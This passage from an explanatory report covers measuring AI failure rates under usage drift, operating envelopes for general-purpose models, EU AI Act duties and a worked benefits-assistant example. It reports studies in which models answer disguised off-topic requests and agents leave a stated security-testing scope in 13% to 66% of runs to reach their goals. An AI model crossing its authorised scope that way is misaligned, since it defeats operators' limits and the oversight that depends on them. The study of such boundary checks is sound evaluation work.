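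The unit of exposure also changes. Claude Code splits a job into many small requests to the model, and Anthropic's classifier labels them as separate tasks. If an agent fails on 1 job in 100 and each job takes 50 requests, its failure rate is 1% per job but 0.02% per request. If people moved the same work from a chatbot to this agent, the rate per request could drop even if just as many jobs failed.

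### Detecting drift

The simplest method is to compare a use's share in two periods and divide the difference by its standard error:

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. With a million messages a month, the standard error of the change in a topic with a 5% share is about 0.03 percentage points, so chance explains almost none of the changes in Signals. But if the charity sorts 500 conversations in each period and the share about distress rises from 30% to 35%, the difference is only 1.7 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise, it would need about 1,400 conversations per period.

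Polls have the same problem. In three polls in March and April 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that 3.0%, 4.4% and then 4.3% of US adults had used Claude in the past week. A one-sided test for an upward trend gave p = 0.045, but a two-sided test, which also allows for a fall, would give about 0.09. Epoch AI also tested the other services in the poll for trends, which made it more likely that at least one would show a trend by chance.

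A change in measurement can look like drift. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that non-work use rose from 48.4% of messages in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026 in version 3.0 of OpenAI's data, which restates the earlier months. OpenAI's original study put non-work use above 70% in June 2025, so comparing that figure with the 67.8% from version 3.0 would show a small fall instead. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) notes that the growth in requests for information is also smaller than in earlier data. A developer that changes its classifier should run the new one on old conversations before comparing periods.

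Comparing shares only works for categories that someone has already defined. To find new uses, a developer can combine conversations from both periods, sort them into clusters with a system like Clio, and look for clusters that come mostly from the later period. Clustering each period separately would be less reliable, because the cluster boundaries could differ between periods. Anthropic found two groups of uses whose share of its API traffic at least doubled between November and February. One was automating sales and outreach, and the other was automated trading.

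Anthropic also reports that almost all the tasks in its February sample had appeared in earlier samples. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the tasks come from O*NET, which covers only jobs, so a new kind of companionship would not show up.

Another warning sign is growth in the category for uses that are unclear or unlisted, which both Signals and the Rutgers study include. But the classifier may instead put a new use under the nearest existing label. Someone who treats ChatGPT as a romantic partner might well be counted under relationships and personal reflection, along with someone who wants advice about a first date. Developers therefore need to examine the large categories as well as the unclassified uses.

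### A fixed-mix index

To separate changes in the model from changes in its use, a developer can keep the old shares and update only the failure rates:

fixed-mix index = sum over strata of share in the base period × current failure rate

This works like a consumer price index, which tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods. Suppose an update cuts every failure rate in the table by 10%. The raw rate still rises from 4.5 per 10,000 in July 2024 to 4.7 with the September 2026 mix, so the model seems worse. The index keeps the July 2024 mix and falls from 4.5 to about 4.05, which shows the 10% improvement.

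The raw rate is still the better guide to how many failures people experience now, and it covers uses that the index leaves out. If 10% of use moved to a new kind of agent task that failed 50 times per 10,000, the raw rate would rise from 4.7 to 9.2, but the index would stay at 4.05 because agent tasks had no share of use in 2024. The developer could include these tasks in the index by updating the base mix every year and multiplying the yearly changes together, but it would still have to publish both figures.

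The index also assumes that each stratum contains the same sort of requests as before. "Everything else" is 37.1% of the September 2026 mix and covers looking up facts, self-expression and requests the classifier couldn't place. If self-expression came to make up more of this group, its failure rate could change even if the model didn't.

### When users move to another product

A product's average failure rate can fall because people take their difficult tasks elsewhere. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's use is difficult coding, which fails 100 times per 10,000 uses, and the rest fails 4 times per 10,000. The average is 13.6 failures per 10,000. If half of the difficult coding moves to a separate agent, the chatbot's average falls to 9.1, an apparent improvement of a third. If the moved tasks fail as often as before, the total number of failures is unchanged.

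A fixed-mix index would correct for this if difficult coding had its own stratum. If all coding shared one stratum, the index would fall too, because the remaining coding tasks would be easier.

Technical work does seem to be moving this way. Signals excludes Codex, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Codex is probably drawing technical work away. Some of the fall in technical help from 13.5% to 4.6% may therefore come from people switching products. On Claude's chat service, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% between August 2025 and February 2026, while on the API it rose by 14%.

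The remedy is a combined rate for all of a company's products, in a unit that means the same in each, such as completed jobs. That won't help when people go to a competitor or stop using AI after a bad experience. Surveys can track some of this movement. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) repeatedly surveys samples of US adults about their AI use, whichever service they use, most recently 2,015 people in October. But it can't show how often each service failed them.

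### When is a new estimate needed?

If only the shares have changed, the developer can apply the existing failure rates to the new mix, which takes little work. New testing is necessary when the failure rates themselves may have changed, for instance after a new model, new tools, different instructions or the arrival of many users from a new group. It is also necessary when a new use has no measured failure rate. A dangerous new use should trigger testing while it is still rare. If such a use makes up 1% of conversations and fails as often as the charity's distress conversations, 200 times per 10,000, it adds only 2 failures per 10,000 conversations to the total.

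Users can also set a limit in advance. If coding stays at 5% of the charity's conversations, its expected failures per 10,000 are:

4.8 + 195 × share of conversations about distress

At a share of 30%, this gives 63.3, as before. If the charity decides to accept no more than 80, it would reach that limit at a share of 38.6%. In a sample of 1,400 conversations, the measured share could easily be off by 2.5 points, so once it passes about 36%, the charity should do more than recalculate. It will need to test the model on its own recent conversations or send more of the people in distress to its volunteers.

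## Can a general-purpose model be given an operating envelope?

A general-purpose model probably can't be given an operating envelope for everything it can do, but a product built on the model can have one. The product's operator can decide who may use it, for which tasks, in which languages and with which tools. Testers can then measure its failure rate under those conditions, and readers will know what the rate covers. The main difficulty is keeping use within the stated conditions.

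### The case for an envelope

Khlaaf compares the problem with aircraft certification. Regulators approve a particular design against specific requirements, and they have no standard method for approving a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf therefore argues that assessors should evaluate the risks of each intended use separately, without first having to learn how to evaluate a general model on every conceivable task.

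Khlaaf's ODD for AI describes a use under five headings:

- the field of application, such as health, law or finance
- the people involved, including users, people whose data the system handles, and human reviewers with a clearly defined role
- the parts of the system through which harm could arise, such as training data, the model or the interface
- characteristics of the people affected, such as age, disability, language and migration status
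- assets that a failure could damage, such as data or money

Assessors have to consider every heading, even where they expect no risk. The headings are useful as a checklist, but they don't set limits. The "Health" heading would set a limit only if someone stated which health questions the product may answer and showed that it answers them well.

McDermid and colleagues want a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. The safety case would link arguments about the general model, the model adapted to its purpose, the whole system around it, and the ethical trade-offs. For instance, a developer might report that its model does worse on unfamiliar inputs. Engineers using the model in a driverless car would then ask whether the differences between French and German road signs could make the car steer dangerously.

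Narrowing the use also makes it easier to list what could go wrong. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that engineers can predict the hazards of a specific function from what it does and where people use it. For a general-purpose model, they would have to consider every function in every setting. A narrow use can also remove hazards. A medical advice service never needs to ask its model how to make chemical weapons, so its designers can make such requests impossible.

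### Text has no speed or weight

*Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) calls it "practically impossible" to construct an equivalent of the operational design domain (ODD) used in automated driving for a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, because nobody can systematically describe all its possible inputs.

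They propose testing the application instead. If a model writes part of a program, the programmers can run the same tests they would run on human-written code, because the tests check the program against its specification. A benefits-advice service can also have a specification and tests, even though the model behind it has neither for benefits advice.

This reply works for narrow products, because an envelope doesn't need continuous scales. An aircraft manual lists permitted kinds of operation, and a robotaxi's ODD can exclude a type of road. But testers can't interpolate between categories as they can between values on a scale. An aircraft that is safe at two weights is very likely safe at the weights in between. A model that gives good advice on housing benefit and on disability benefit may still give bad advice to someone who claims both, so testers have to try combinations too.

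### Who checks the boundary?

A driverless car can check whether it is inside its operating envelope by comparing its position with a map. For text, an AI model usually judges whether a request is in scope, either the assistant itself or a separate model, and it makes mistakes. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how often in *OffTopicEval*. They gave each model instructions for 21 narrow assistants, such as one for a bank and one for medical appointments. They then asked permitted questions and 3,351 exam questions unrelated to the assistant's job, the latter both plainly and after another model had rewritten them to look relevant.

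| Model | Permitted questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. But the differences are large enough that an operator can't assume a capable model will keep to its instructions. One lapse can also lead to others. The open model Llama 3.3, acting as a human resources assistant, refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53% after it had answered a disguised one.

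Agents may also cross a boundary because their goal lies beyond it. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents security-testing tasks with a stated scope. When agents could reach the goal only by leaving that scope, they left it in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model.

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested models that check whether a coding agent's actions have permission. Every model missed fewer forbidden actions when it had a precise written statement of what the agent was allowed to do. But the study took these statements from the benchmark's answers, so they lacked the gaps a real operator's rules would have. It also didn't cover attackers who adapt to the checker.

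A second model can check the first, but McDermid and colleagues warn that two systems with the same underlying model or training data may fail in the same way at the same time. Limits on tools are more dependable because ordinary software can enforce them. An assistant without permission to submit a form can't submit one, however a user words the request. When a limit depends on a model's judgement, the operator has to measure the model's errors and include them in the failure rate.

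### What restriction costs

Much of the value of a general model comes from its breadth. Someone can ask it about a benefits letter, then a tenancy dispute, then their child's homework.

A narrowly trained model can even do worse in its own field than a general one. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) gives the example of BloombergGPT, which Bloomberg trained mainly on financial text. It beat general models such as GPT-3 on financial tasks, but the more powerful GPT-4 later beat it on those tasks and also did well on many others.

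An envelope avoids this drawback because it restricts how people use a model without limiting what the model learns. A benefits service can run on the best general model available and decline requests that aren't about benefits. The people it turns away are still left without help, and they may take a serious problem to a general chatbot that has no envelope. It is also impossible to write an envelope for uses that nobody has thought of yet. Envelopes therefore make most sense where a failure would be serious and the operator can offer something better than a refusal.

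### The written domain and the real one

Even a precise description may not match the conditions in which a model works. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid show an image model that labelled street art on a building as a bus. People describe driving conditions in terms of weather, signs and road layouts, while the model processes arrays of numbers. Fog is hard for people, but the model may have more trouble with something a person wouldn't think to list. Ryan and McDermid worry that testing only against the human description creates false confidence.

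Language models have the same problem. In the tests by Angell and colleagues, rewording a question could change the risk of a harmful answer enormously, but a domain described in ordinary language would almost certainly include both wordings or exclude both.

Ryan and McDermid would still use a written domain to design the system, but they would then probe the trained model to find where it works and watch for gaps between the two during use. They would retrain only when a gap was dangerous and they had no better way to handle it. They admit that they don't know how feasible this is, and each new version of the model could move the gaps. A written domain is therefore best treated as a list of conditions to test, since it isn't evidence that the model works in them.

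### Limits already in use

Developers and operators already limit general models in several ways:

| Limit | What it bounds | How a breach comes to light | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Purposes, such as fraud | Automated checks, reports and staff reviews, often afterwards | A refusal, a warning or a suspended account |
| Product for one domain | Tasks, and sometimes users | The model's own judgement or a topic classifier | A refusal or a referral elsewhere |
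| Access for vetted users | Who can use a risky ability | Identity checks, then monitoring | The developer denies or withdraws access |
| Age limit | Who can use a product, or which version | A declared age, an estimate from behaviour or an identity document | A blocked account or extra safeguards |
| Safety classifier | The content of requests and answers | A model scores the text | A blocked answer or a human review |
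| Rerouting | Which model answers sensitive messages | A model looks for signs such as distress | Another model writes the reply |

Most of these limits prohibit certain uses, and none by itself shows users how often the model fails at the permitted ones. A product for one domain comes closest to having an operating envelope, because its operator could test the permitted tasks and publish the results.

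Detection is often weak. Anthropic's safety classifiers missed most of one cluster of unrestricted role play, and an age limit that relies on self-declaration does not stop children who lie about their age.

Rerouting most resembles what a driverless car does when it leaves its ODD, because the system switches to a mode meant to be safer. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had started sending sensitive conversations to safer models. The benefit depends on how well the system detects these conversations as well as on the second model. If the ordinary model fails on 10% of crisis messages, the safer one fails on 2%, and the detector catches 80% of such messages, the overall failure rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%. If the missed messages are so unclear that the ordinary model fails on 30% of them, the overall rate is 7.6%.

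### Smaller domains and domains learned from data

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving individual components their own small domains, or micro-ODDs. Their example is a car with several simple backup systems. Forward radar with emergency braking suits slow traffic, while cameras that look further ahead and adjust the speed suit a highway. A detector identifies the situation and selects the matching backup. Each backup has an easier job than one that must work everywhere, so engineers can give stronger evidence that it works. They also need strong evidence that the detector works, because an error could activate the wrong backup.

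This idea could also apply to a benefits assistant. Calculating how much money someone should get has measurable axes, such as income, savings and rent, even though the conversation as a whole doesn't. A conventional program could check the model's figure for single adults with one job, and a human adviser could handle everyone else.

Another approach is to learn the boundary from examples. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, represent each known operating condition as a point with numerical coordinates, such as speed and altitude. A new condition gets a score for its closeness to each known point:

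closeness = e^(−d²/2)

Here d is the distance divided by a width that the method sets for that point. (This is a simplified version of their formula, which lets the width differ between coordinates.) The overall membership score combines these values:

membership = 1 − (1 − closeness to point 1) × (1 − closeness to point 2) × …

A condition one width from one point and two widths from another has closeness values of 0.61 and 0.14, so its membership score is about 0.66. The condition counts as inside the domain if this score reaches a threshold.

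The threshold comes from a false-exclusion budget, the share of in-domain cases that the operator is willing to reject. With a budget of 5%, the method sets the threshold so that about 95% of in-domain cases it hasn't yet used should pass. If a known out-of-domain case scores too high, the method shrinks the width around the point that contributes most to that score, and repeats this until every such case is safely outside.

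This gives a clear and repeatable boundary. The budget limits how many in-domain cases are wrongly excluded, but not how many new out-of-domain cases are accepted, and that limit holds only while future use resembles the examples.

Text would first need numerical coordinates. An embedding supplies these, but texts with similar meanings can differ greatly in how likely the model is to fail on them. Embeddings also come from a neural network, and Christensen and colleagues left out neural detectors because a learned detector would need separate safety evidence and its own ODD.

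Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, look inside the language model instead, which is close to what Ryan and McDermid had in mind. They use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features. Their method learns from permitted requests alone which features tend to follow one another from layer to layer, and it treats unusual sequences as a sign that a request is out of scope. Requests from a completely different source were much easier to detect than requests in the same style on a different topic, which are the kind of out-of-scope request a benefits assistant would get most often. Performance also fell sharply for the smaller of the two models they tested when there were 150 narrowly defined purposes.

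An operator can also train a topic classifier before its product has any users. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) trained one on invented pairs of instructions and user messages, half of them off-topic. Real traffic is usually less balanced, and where off-topic messages are rare, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms, as with the classifier for distress.

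Aviation is further along in requiring defined domains for AI. According to *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (Werner, 2025), the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, calls for an operational design domain (ODD) for each AI component, and developers use the ODD to manage their data. In its guidance, EASA also asks developers to show that the data are complete and representative of that domain. EASA doesn't prescribe a format for the ODD, so Werner proposes tables based on a standard for automated driving.

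The number of combinations of conditions grows quickly here too. Some combinations can't occur, but Christensen and colleagues note that the links between variables, such as how landing speed depends on the weather, are among the hardest things to define in advance. Even so, the developer of an aviation component can at least name the variables.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems largely by their intended purpose, which is the use, and the conditions of use, that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. For a high-risk system, the provider must assess the risks of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. Organisations that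 use the system must follow the instructions.

On paper, this is quite like an aircraft's flight manual. The main difference is that the FAA approves the manual, whereas for most high-risk uses the AI provider checks its own compliance.

The same software can move to a different risk category when its purpose changes. A system that a public authority uses to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits is normally high-risk, but a charity's assistant that only explains the rules probably isn't. If a benefits office adopted that assistant to assess claims, the office would have changed the assistant's purpose and could take on the legal duties of a provider.

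These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that an amending law postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had come out.

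General-purpose models don't fit this scheme because they have no single purpose, so the Act gives their providers separate duties. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address threats to fundamental rights and risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

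The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

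Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply. The Commission presents it as comparable to a technical standard, but the European Parliament's briefing points out that only an official standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and the Commission hasn't requested one for these models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that one of the Code's commitments requires a provider to decide who oversees the most serious risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work of managing them, and who provides assurance.

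These duties make someone responsible for a model's worst dangers, but they don't require a tested range of ordinary uses. The law comes closest to requiring an operating envelope when a company declares a high-risk purpose. Those rules may give little protection to a person who asks a general chatbot about their benefits, because the provider never offered the chatbot for that purpose.

### A worked example

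Suppose the charity with the text service also wants an assistant for questions about welfare benefits. It could begin with these limits:

| | Inside the envelope | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Adults in England asking about their own claim | Children, people asking for someone else, officials deciding claims |
| Tasks | Explaining eligibility, evidence, deadlines and appeals | Immigration, debt, predicting the result of an appeal |
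| Languages | English and Polish | All others |
| Tools | Searching official guidance, using a benefits calculator | Submitting forms, changing records |

Software permissions enforce the limits on tools. The charity asks for the user's age and location at the start, and a classifier checks the language and topic of every message. Frequent checks also interrupt more valid conversations. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of valid messages, and these errors are independent, it will interrupt about 18% of valid 20-message conversations.

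When a conversation leaves the envelope, the assistant stops giving advice, explains why, and offers to pass the conversation to a human adviser. If someone may be in immediate danger, it gives them a crisis number at once. The charity has to test this fallback too, because a callback the next morning would come too late for someone whose appeal is due at midnight.

The charity counts a failure when the assistant's advice could make someone lose money or miss a deadline. It divides conversations into 16 strata by task (four), language (two) and whether they concern disability benefits or other benefits. A general model would need far more strata. If the charity reviewed 600 conversations in each stratum, or 9,600 in all, an overall failure rate of 50 per 10,000 would have a 95% interval of roughly 36 to 64, but the rate for any single stratum would be very uncertain.

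Suppose that 10,000 people each have one conversation with the service. Of these conversations, 8,000 belong inside the envelope and fail 0.5% of the time. The other 2,000 belong outside and would fail 10% of the time if the assistant answered them. These failure rates are invented and are the same for every model. The next table combines them with the error rates that Lei and colleagues measured, assuming one check per conversation.

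| Boundary check | Conversations answered | Failures | Failures per 10,000 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 8,000 | 40 | 50 |
| GPT-5, plainly off-topic requests | 7,956 | 43 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, disguised requests | 8,080 | 49 | 61 |
| GPT-5, disguised requests | 8,657 | 113 | 130 |

The assistant's advice is equally good in every row, but mistakes at the boundary can raise its failure rate from 50 to 130. Real users would rarely disguise exam questions as benefits questions, but the charity should still expect some requests that are hard to classify. For example, a question about how a visa affects a claim looks relevant without any disguise.

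If reviewers removed every conversation that belonged outside the envelope, the published rate would return to 50 in all four rows. In the last row, that would hide 73 failures that happened to real people. The charity should therefore report the rate across all conversations the assistant answered.

Wrongful rejections can distort the rate in the other direction. Say 800 of the 8,000 valid conversations are complicated and account for 24 of the 40 failures. If the classifier turns away half of these complicated conversations, and half of their failures with them, the assistant will have 28 failures in 7,600 conversations, or 37 per 10,000. Turning them away may be good for users if the human advisers do better, but 37 is not the failure rate for the envelope as written. An operator could lower its rate further by rejecting every difficult case, so it should also publish the share of valid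 conversations that it turns away.

The envelope doesn't remove the effect of drift either. If 40% of conversations belonged outside the envelope instead of 20%, the rate in the Claude Opus 4.1 row would rise from 61 to 79 per 10,000, even if the model, classifier and written limits stayed the same.
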